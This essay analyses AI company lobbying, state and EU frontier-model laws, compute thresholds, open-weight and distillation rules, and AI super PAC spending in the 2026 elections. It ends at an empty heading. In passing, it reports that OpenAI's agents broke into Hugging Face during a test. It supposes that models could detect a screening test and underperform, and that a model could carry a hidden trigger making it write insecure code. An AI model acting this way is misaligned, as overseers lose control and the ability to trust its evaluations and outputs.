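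Spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a total of about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO uses a broader count than the table's sources, so its totals differ, but the trend is the same. Lobbyists for other industries have also taken up AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 26 percent of all federal lobbyists worked on it at least once in 2025, compared with 11 percent in 2022.

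POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants stricter AI rules, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The filings can't confirm this because they don't record which side a company took. Anthropic, one of the three companies POGO counted, supported SB 53. Some of the money also goes to issues other than safety law, so a company can double its lobbying without asking for any new safety rule. Axios reports that in early 2026 Anthropic lobbied on military procurement and acceptable uses of its models because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's filing listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing.

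AI companies can also have far more at stake than they spend on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares publicly. If a blocked release would cut a company's value by 10 percent, or $100 billion, then lowering the chance of a block by one percentage point is worth $1 billion. That is almost 300 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

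### Did the requests change as the companies grew?

OpenAI's requests changed between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 it had the best model on the market and asked for licences. By March 2025 it had far more revenue and strong competitors, some of which gave their models away, and it asked for relief from state laws. If it had wanted licences only to protect its lead, it should have wanted them even more once DeepSeek appeared. Instead, it asked in 2025 for a ban on some Chinese models, which would have protected it from DeepSeek without requiring it to apply for a licence itself.

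Politics is another explanation. In 2023 senators from both parties were asking AI companies how to regulate them. In 2025 the new administration considered regulation an obstacle, and a company that wanted its help with data centres and copyright had a reason to agree. But Microsoft had changed its position before the 2024 election, so the change of administration can't be the whole explanation.

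Anthropic's record is more mixed. As it grew, it went from proposing tests and registration to supporting state laws and then to drafting a federal law with mandatory evaluations, so in some ways it asked for more regulation. But the 2026 draft also included preemption of state laws, which it had not asked for in 2025, and strict conditions the government would have to meet before blocking a model. Those conditions would be very valuable to a company about to sell shares, because investors dislike the risk that a government will suddenly block its main product.

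Google, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz changed their requests less. Those requests match what the companies sell or invest in more closely than how old the companies are. Meta defended open-weight models while it was giving them away, and Nvidia has opposed export limits throughout.

Uber and OpenAI both asked for regulation before they were profitable. Uber was losing money when it helped write the ride-hailing laws of the 2010s, and it did not make an annual operating profit until 2023. But taxi law threatened to shut Uber down, so it needed new rules to survive, while no law stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. The licence Altman asked for would have restricted a business that was already mostly legal. His request is harder to explain as self-interest than Uber's were, unless the licence would have hurt OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI.

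The order of events also differed between ride-hailing and AI. Uber first resisted rules, then shaped mild ones, and asked for a rule that would hold back a competitor only after Waymo threatened it. In the United States, OpenAI and Microsoft first asked for a strict rule and later argued for milder ones, although both had already lobbied for lighter duties in Europe. In ride-hailing, the later requests look like entry-barrier capture. In AI, mainly the 2023 licensing proposal looks like that, while the later campaigns for preemption and limits on liability may be corrosive capture.

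## Would the AI safety rules on offer keep competitors out?

A licence like the one Sam Altman proposed in 2023 is more likely to keep competitors out than any other rule AI companies have asked for. No American legislature has passed one. California and New York have instead passed reporting duties that mostly exempt small firms, and these duties do little to protect the leading companies. Protection from lawsuits and limits on open-weight models could be worth much more to those companies.

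### A licence to train or release

A company that breaks a reporting rule pays a fine and stays in business, but under a licensing rule it can't sell a model until the agency approves it. If a start-up spends $20 million a month and the agency takes six months to decide, the delay costs the start-up $120 million, even if the tests are free. An incumbent may wait just as long for permission to release its next model, but it still earns revenue from the models the agency has already approved.

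Officials also have a reason to approve models slowly. If they approve one that causes a disaster, they will take the blame, while hardly anyone will notice if a useful model comes out a year late. Incumbents would probably cope with the delays better than newcomers, because they would know the staff, have practice with the forms, and perhaps even have helped to design the tests.

It is less clear how much a licence would add to the existing barriers. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most advanced models already tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A company that can spend billions on training can afford to apply for a licence. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among the companies a step behind, and a licence requirement would hurt those companies more if it applied to them too.

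Concentration also has mixed effects on safety. A company with few rivals is under less pressure to rush out a model, but if everyone uses the same model, a flaw in it affects everyone at once. Vipra and Korinek therefore want regulators to set safety standards for the leading models and keep the market open to challengers.

The safety case for a licence is that fines and lawsuits come too late and can't take more than a company has. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can lose only $1 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will delay a model that shows signs of trouble, by choice or because they have to. Amodei runs an incumbent company, but that doesn't weaken his argument.

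A licence required before release lets the agency test a finished model, but it wouldn't prevent earlier accidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A licence required before training would cover that stage, but the agency would have no model to test. It would probably assess the company's staff, security and past record instead, which would favour companies that have trained such models before.

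The main proposals of 2026 are milder. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's leaked draft bill, under which developers could release a model unless the government showed that it was extremely dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on the government makes this much less of a barrier than a licence, but it also protects the public less when the evidence is unclear.

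A legislature that wanted to require a licence could reduce the harm to competition by giving the agency a deadline. If the agency had to answer within 45 days, and silence counted as approval, the delay would cost the start-up at most $30 million instead of $120 million. But an agency with too few staff would then approve some dangerous models by default. The government could also publish its tests in advance and pay for them itself. Publishing the tests would help newcomers prepare, but it would also make it easier to train a model to pass them.

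### Who has to report, and what

The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* criticises well-meaning guardrails that "double as moats" and that lawmakers write with help from the companies they regulate. This criticism is much weaker for the reporting laws than for a licence, because of the limits in the table.

| Rule | Status | Training operations | Financial test | Maximum fine |
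|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | 10% of the cost of training, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
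| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | In force since August 2025 | Over 10^25 | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model at California's limit of 10^26 operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Training one at the 10^25 limit would cost about $14 million. Almost any company that passes California's limit can therefore afford a few safety staff, at least until computing gets much cheaper.

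SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained or started training a model above the limit. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives smaller frontier developers fairly light duties. When they release such a model, they must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report dangers.

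A frontier developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The fines apply only to these large developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its report would not owe the $1 million.

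The revenue of parent companies and other affiliates also counts, so Google could not avoid the heavier duties by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. But an independent start-up keeps its exemption if a big company buys a minority stake without gaining control.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026. The text from the New York State Senate requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

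New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, and developers don't have to pass a safety test to file it, so the requirement is only a bit like a licence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier models.

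The EU's rules reach much smaller companies. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. On the assumptions above, such a model could cost as little as $139,000. Its developer must document the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation.

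The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that tools a company uses only internally mostly fall outside these rules. The EU law has no revenue exemption, so it is more likely than California's to burden a small developer.

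### What the duties would cost

Official estimates of the cost of these duties are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission looked at a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses. It estimated that a quality-management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. California's heavier duties probably cost a frontier developer more than that. Suppose they cost $5 million a year, enough for about ten specialists and some outside evaluators, and the lighter duties cost $200,000.

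| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no frontier model | $100 million | $0 | 0% |
| Frontier developer below the revenue limit | $400 million | $200,000 | 0.05% |
| Frontier developer just above it | $550 million | $5 million | 0.9% |
| Frontier developer far above it | $50 billion | $5 million | 0.01% |

The company just above the limit has the heaviest burden, as mid-sized firms generally do under American regulation. But a cost of 0.9 percent of revenue is unlikely to drive it out of business, so the largest company would gain few customers from the rule and have little reason to lobby for it as a way to hurt competitors.

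The jump at $500 million may discourage some growth. A company that earns 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales needs another $25 million in sales to earn back the $5 million. A legislature could fix this by phasing in the duties between, say, $300 million and $1 billion. Some companies would then publish less about their risks than they do now, which is a small loss.

New York could improve its law without weakening safety by basing the regulator's fees on revenue. Large developers must pay for the regulator in "pro rata" shares, but the law doesn't specify whether these depend on revenue. If the regulator costs $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each pays $2 million. If they split it by revenue, the smallest might pay only a few tens of thousands of dollars.

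For the biggest developers, these sums are tiny. The researcher Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $4.5 million an hour. The $5 million for compliance would cover a little over an hour of that spending, and California's maximum fine would cover about 13 minutes.

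With fines that small, SB 53 is more plausibly too weak than a barrier to entry. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Under SB 53, developers have to report a loss of control only if someone dies or gets hurt, or if the event fits another of the law's narrow categories. Legislators could also require reports of serious near misses without adding much cost, since developers would write a report only when something went wrong.

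Legislators have already given up some safety to keep costs down. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, so that an auditing industry had time to grow. The delay made sense for competition, because otherwise the biggest developers could have hired the few good auditors first. But the final law dropped the audit requirement. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require anyone to check whether their safety claims are true.

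The exemption for low revenue also creates a gap. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing counts as small, however dangerous its model is. Measuring a company's size by its spending instead of its revenue would close this gap, and wouldn't hurt competition much because a company that spends billions on computing can afford to comply. California still has time to consider this, since it must review the law's definitions every year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that which companies to cover is one of the choices the state faces in putting SB 53 into practice.

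The law may also get stricter soon. In November 2026, California released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Meeting mandatory standards could cost far more than $5 million, so an exemption from them might matter a lot, even though an exemption from reporting duties hardly does.

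### When leading models fall below the limit

A compute threshold is supposed to cover the most powerful models and leave other developers alone. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave good evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer covers the most powerful models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he said most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that set new records.

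Anthropic's figure seems to be directly comparable with California's. SB 53 counts the original training and any later changes the developer makes to the model, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figure also includes this later training, and quotes Kaplan's remark that many models used "considerably less" than the limit.

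Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer under SB 53. One reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the law's limit of 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough. But the duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply only to models above that limit, so Anthropic could legally release a record-breaking model below it without a report. A competitor that trained only efficient models below the limit would have no duties under the law, even with revenue of $10 billion.

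Chinese developers were already below the limit. Researchers usually estimate training operations as

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model behind its success in January 2025. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's limit and a third of the EU's.

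The 10^26 limit mostly doesn't keep newcomers out, because a clever one can stay under it. If that newcomer's model is dangerous, the limit also fails as a safety rule. Lowering the limit would cover more of the powerful models, but also more small firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that any fixed limit will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply, since what counts as frontier AI today will soon be ordinary.

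The same improvement in algorithms can also bring dangerous models under a fixed computing limit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* puts efficiency gains at around 400 percent a year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. A limit can therefore miss dangerous models even while it covers harmless ones.

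Anthropic's draft federal bill used a limit of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

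Sacks may be right about the largest models, but Kaplan's statement a few days later undermines the comparison. If record-setting Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the draft's limit of 10^25. The draft also had a revenue test of $500 million. If that test works like California's, most start-ups would be exempt however much computing they used. Sacks's worry would be more serious if Congress kept the computing limit and dropped the revenue test.

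OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies pace themselves by "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to push this loss below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would restrain the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, so it would hardly protect incumbents.

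But pretraining loss can fail to reflect most of what makes a model powerful. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could create other dangers. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models they already do.

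Ability tests are a better guide to danger, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies. If a full evaluation costs $2 million, a small developer might pay that just to show that its model is harmless. The government could offer a cheap screening test and require a full evaluation only of models that do well on it. The screening test would miss some dangerous models, especially if they could recognise it and underperform.

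*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends regulating companies instead of models. For example, a law could cover every model from any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI computing. This would include Anthropic's efficient models and exempt nearly every start-up, but it would miss a small company with one very dangerous model, such as one specialised for designing viruses.

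Mehta suggests a formula for the potential harm from a model that a company uses internally:

score = C × A × R

where C is the model's training computing, adjusted for efficiency. A is its freedom to act without supervision and R is how many systems and users it can affect. Both run from 0 to 1, relative to the highest level in the industry. A research model with 2 × 10^26 operations, A of 0.5 and R of 0.01 scores 10^24. A widely used agent with only 5 × 10^25 operations, A of 0.9 and R of 0.8 scores 3.6 × 10^25, or 36 times as much.

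This would help newcomers, because a model with few users gets a low score. But R can rise overnight when a company connects its model to other systems. Mehta would recalculate the score when that happens and set a minimum R for very capable models. A and R are still estimates, and companies would have a strong incentive to underestimate them, so the score would be easier to cheat than a compute threshold, which is cruder.

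The EU handles exceptions more simply. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. These exceptions make the threshold less important, but companies can lobby over each one.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with enough chips can offer an open-weight model to customers, so such a model can do more to hold prices down than any start-up with a closed one. If open-weight models forced a company with $10 billion in revenue to charge 10 percent less than it otherwise would, getting rid of them would be worth about $1 billion a year to that company. That is 200 times what the reporting duties cost it in the example above.

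A rule can make open weights illegal without mentioning them. A law might, for example, require every developer to watch for people using its model to plan attacks. A closed developer can do this on its own servers, but an open developer usually can't see what people do with their copies. It also can't guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place, because people with a copy can often remove them cheaply.

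SB 1047 might have kept some competitors out. Under the bill, an altered copy would have counted as a new model only if someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million altering it. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing and money, so the original developer could have remained partly responsible for the result. A careful developer would still have had a defence, but it might have decided that publishing the weights wasn't worth the legal risk.

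SB 53 avoids this problem. It requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, which leaves them free to publish the weights. An open developer has to publish the same reports as a closed one and doesn't have to control what other people do with its model.

The security case for stricter rules is still strong for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a closed developer discovers this danger a month after release, it can block the dangerous requests, whereas an open developer can only ask people who downloaded the model to delete it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change as models improve.

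A law could require developers to test an open model with its safeguards removed, and forbid publication only if it gave serious help with a mass-casualty attack. Most open models would pass and keep competing. This is less safe than a general ban on open models because testers will sometimes miss a dangerous ability, and a published model can't be recalled.

### Chinese models and copied answers

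A ban on Chinese models would also affect American companies that build products with them. Suppose a start-up pays $1 million a year to run a Chinese open-weight model on rented chips and would have to pay $5 million for a comparable closed American one. The ban would cost the start-up $4 million a year, and the American developer would gain a customer. An established software company with $10 billion in revenue could easily absorb the same increase.

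A downloaded copy of a Chinese model can run without sending data to China, unlike DeepSeek's own app, but it could contain a hidden flaw that makes it write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers can look for such flaws but can't prove that there are none. This risk is a stronger reason to keep the model out of weapons systems and power stations than to ban it from a shop's customer-service page.

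The government could test particular Chinese models and publish a digital fingerprint of each file that passed. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, so a company could check that its copy matched the tested file exactly. Small firms would get a cheap model without paying for their own security tests. But many companies would then rely on the same test, so a flaw it missed would affect them all.

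Rules against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) raise a similar conflict. At $10 per million tokens, ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost a competitor $100,000. Those answers wouldn't be enough to build a leading model, but they could save a newcomer a lot of expensive work. The company that paid for the original research gets only the $100,000, and it has less reason to do the research if everyone can copy its work this cheaply.

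Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, produces copies that may lack the original's safeguards, and it can also get around compute thresholds. SB 53 counts the operations a developer uses to train and modify its own model, but doesn't mention those that went into the stronger model.

A general ban on distillation would protect incumbents from American newcomers and university researchers as well as from Chinese companies. A narrower law could punish the use of fake accounts and the deliberate copying of dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computers. It would still let people train on a model's answers if they had bought them openly and the seller allowed it. Some dangerous skills would spread through lawful purchases, but even a complete ban would be hard to enforce in China.

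The leading companies would also need to share information to catch large copying operations, because one operation may use several companies' models. Sharing can improve security, but competitors who meet to decide which customers to cut off may also agree to cut off a promising rival. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that sharing safety information directly could break competition law, and suggests that the government or another independent body handle it. An independent body could pass on evidence of fake accounts without letting the companies agree on whom to serve. It would probably be slower than direct contact, and some copying would continue in the meantime.

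### Rules that remove duties

Overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would save start-ups little, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue has few duties under either law, and one without a frontier model has none. Almost all the savings would go to the largest developers. Supporters of preemption often argue that start-ups can't cope with fifty sets of state rules. That is a good argument about some AI laws, such as rules on hiring software, which can apply to small businesses, but a poor one for overriding these two.

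Overriding the state duties without a good replacement wouldn't raise a barrier to newcomers. It would slightly reduce the advantage they get from being exempt, and it would give the public less information about the most powerful models. If industry influence led Congress to do this, the problem would be corrosive capture.

As a partial solution, SB 53 already lets California accept a report made under a federal rule in place of its own incident report, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. New York has a similar provision, but the developer must send the state a copy. Congress could extend this approach to all the frontier duties, so that a company would write a single report and the states would keep their rules if the federal one was weaker. The drawbacks for safety are small. States would lose some chances to experiment with different reports, and a federal rule might be as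 strict on paper but badly enforced.

Liability shields can hurt competitors more directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies authorised and overseen by the government certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. In return, people could not sue a certified developer for harm its users caused by misusing its model. Certification would be voluntary, and several bodies would compete to provide it. Dean Ball, who wrote the proposal, has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi.

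Suppose certification costs $5 million a year and protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse, which every developer otherwise expects to cost 1 percent of its revenue. An incumbent with revenue of $10 billion pays $5 million to avoid $100 million in claims. A start-up with revenue of $100 million expects only $1 million in claims, so it would lose money by getting certified. The incumbent's costs fall to 0.05 percent of its revenue, while the start-up's stay at 1 percent.

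An open-weight developer might not be able to get certified, however much it spent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes encouraging safeguards such as monitoring for illicit use, but acknowledges that open developers often can't do this. If certification required monitoring, closed developers could get certified and be protected from lawsuits, while many of their open competitors could not.

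These effects depend on the price of certification and the standard it uses. Certifiers could charge in proportion to revenue, so that the start-up paid $50,000 instead of $5 million, and they could offer open developers a separate standard based on tests before release. Both changes would help competition, but they would also give more companies protection from lawsuits, and protected companies have less to lose from carelessness. Certifiers would then have to make developers careful, as the threat of lawsuits used to, while competing for the same developers' business.

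Lawmakers could limit that danger by protecting a certified developer only if it had followed its own safety plan and had not been negligent. Victims would keep their strongest claims, and the protection would mainly stop weak lawsuits early. This narrower protection would be worth less to incumbents, so fewer would volunteer for the higher standard. Unless certification were compulsory, the companies that stayed out could be the ones that most needed checking.

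## What is AI money in the 2026 US elections meant to buy?

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections to influence which legislators write AI rules and what they dare to propose. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Much of it went to candidates who were going to win anyway, which does little to change who sits in Congress but could win the industry friends there. The money spent against candidates may have been meant to frighten other politicians as much as to defeat those candidates.

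### The crypto industry's example

The AI groups copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's donors built up a huge fund and used it to attack candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and to help friendly candidates in both parties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending on the 2024 elections at $200 million.

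Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake said he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". But Brown might well have lost anyway, since Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 percentage points that year and Brown lost by less than four.

In 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. CNBC presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. The spending probably helped, though Trump wanted the law too.

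Fairshake also claimed that 91 percent of its candidates won in 2024. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the technology writer Molly White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which Fairshake gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves its record. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If it had picked sides in those 18 by coin toss, it would still have expected to win about 90 percent of all 92 races.

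### Leading the Future

The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to spend $100 million supporting friendly politicians in both parties and opposing those it saw as holding back the industry. Its main aim is a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws.

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the Leading the Future network $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. These gifts make up about 93 percent of the $80.8 million the network has raised according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records. With so few donors, the network mostly avoids the free-rider problem that makes it hard for a large industry to fund a campaign.

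Other sources give higher totals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts donations from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claimed more than $140 million by April. The lower total given above fits better with the network's accounts, which show that by the autumn its lead committee had paid out about $52 million and the whole network had $34 million left. The higher totals may include pledges, or money for the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

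The network had spent $37.6 million for or against federal candidates by early December. It spent half of that supporting Republicans, 28 percent supporting Democrats, and 22 percent opposing a single Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. In Utah, Think Big ran an advertisement saying a Democratic candidate had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior", and neither group's message mentioned AI.

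### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and has mostly fought attempts to override state AI laws. It also has one super PAC for each party, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its advertisements also praise or attack Trump, depending on the audience.

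Much of its money comes from an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, which can keep its donors secret. The nonprofit says it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Koltai found that it had given its three super PACs a total of $24.3 million. CNBC puts the network's spending on House and Senate candidates at about $20 million by the end of June.

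Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, which is a nonprofit, not a super PAC. Anthropic says both gifts were exclusively for the nonprofit's public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did give $1 million to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

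The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less than it seems, because one donor's money can replace another's. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $40 million on elections. If Anthropic gives it $20 million for education, the nonprofit can spend all $60 million from the other donors on elections without breaking Anthropic's terms. Public First Action may not have done this, but outsiders can't check because it doesn't publish full accounts of its gifts and spending.

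### Meta's money in the states

Meta has concentrated on state elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both support another for California's legislative races. One of Meta's committees is Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, estimated that more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Meta's share is uncertain. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had found only $1.9 million from Meta's committees by 22 June. Totals for federal races exclude this spending.

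State races are a sensible target for a company that dislikes state AI laws. States have passed nearly all the American rules on powerful models, and a state legislator's campaign costs far less than a senator's. If a competitive state race costs $1 million and a competitive Senate race $50 million, a company can fund 50 state races for the price of one Senate race.

### The fight over Alex Bores

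The two main networks fought their biggest battle in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary, which practically decides the seat in such a Democratic district.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. It supported the final RAISE Act, but CNBC reports that it opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. The spending makes more sense as a warning to the next legislator who wants a strict bill than as an attempt to change the RAISE Act, which the governor had already weakened.

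Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from Public First and Leading the Future together, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million supporting Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts pro-Bores spending at $19 million by including other groups that favour AI safeguards. By either count, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin.

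Bores lost on 23 June to another member of the state assembly, Micah Lasher, who got 39 percent of the vote. Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so it would be wrong to credit Leading the Future with Bores's defeat. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its silence as a sign that it knew it was not responsible.

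But the race doesn't show that the attacks were useless either, because a single election can't separate their effect from that of Public First's advertisements. If the attacks took five points from Bores and the advertisements won him five, the result would be the same as if nobody had spent anything. The race does show that outspending an opponent isn't enough to win, and that a candidate attacked by a network can lose to someone who doesn't agree with the network either. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is the opposite of what an industry hoping for quiet deregulation would want.

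By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First supported except Bores. These records are weak evidence about the effect of money, for the same reason as Fairshake's. Rogelberg cites Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, as saying the networks mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

### Safe seats and Delaware companies

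After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge analysed FEC records in late October and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) quotes Sledge's explanation that the networks may want "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. A few friends could plausibly help block a law, because a committee chair can delay a bill and 41 senators can block most bills. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws. A few friends in safe seats could help write such a law, but passing it would take a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

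The Intercept's analysis also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). American Mission paid $17.4 million to one, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered everything from consulting to producing and placing advertisements.

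The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter limits on political money, complained to the FEC in May. It alleges that the Delaware companies hide which consultants, pollsters and advertising firms did the work, information that election law requires a super PAC to disclose. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. In October, the FEC didn't have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint.

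Even if the complaint is right, the Delaware companies hide who received the money, not who gave it. Secret donors to nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action are the bigger problem for voters who want to know whose interests an advertisement serves.

### The November results

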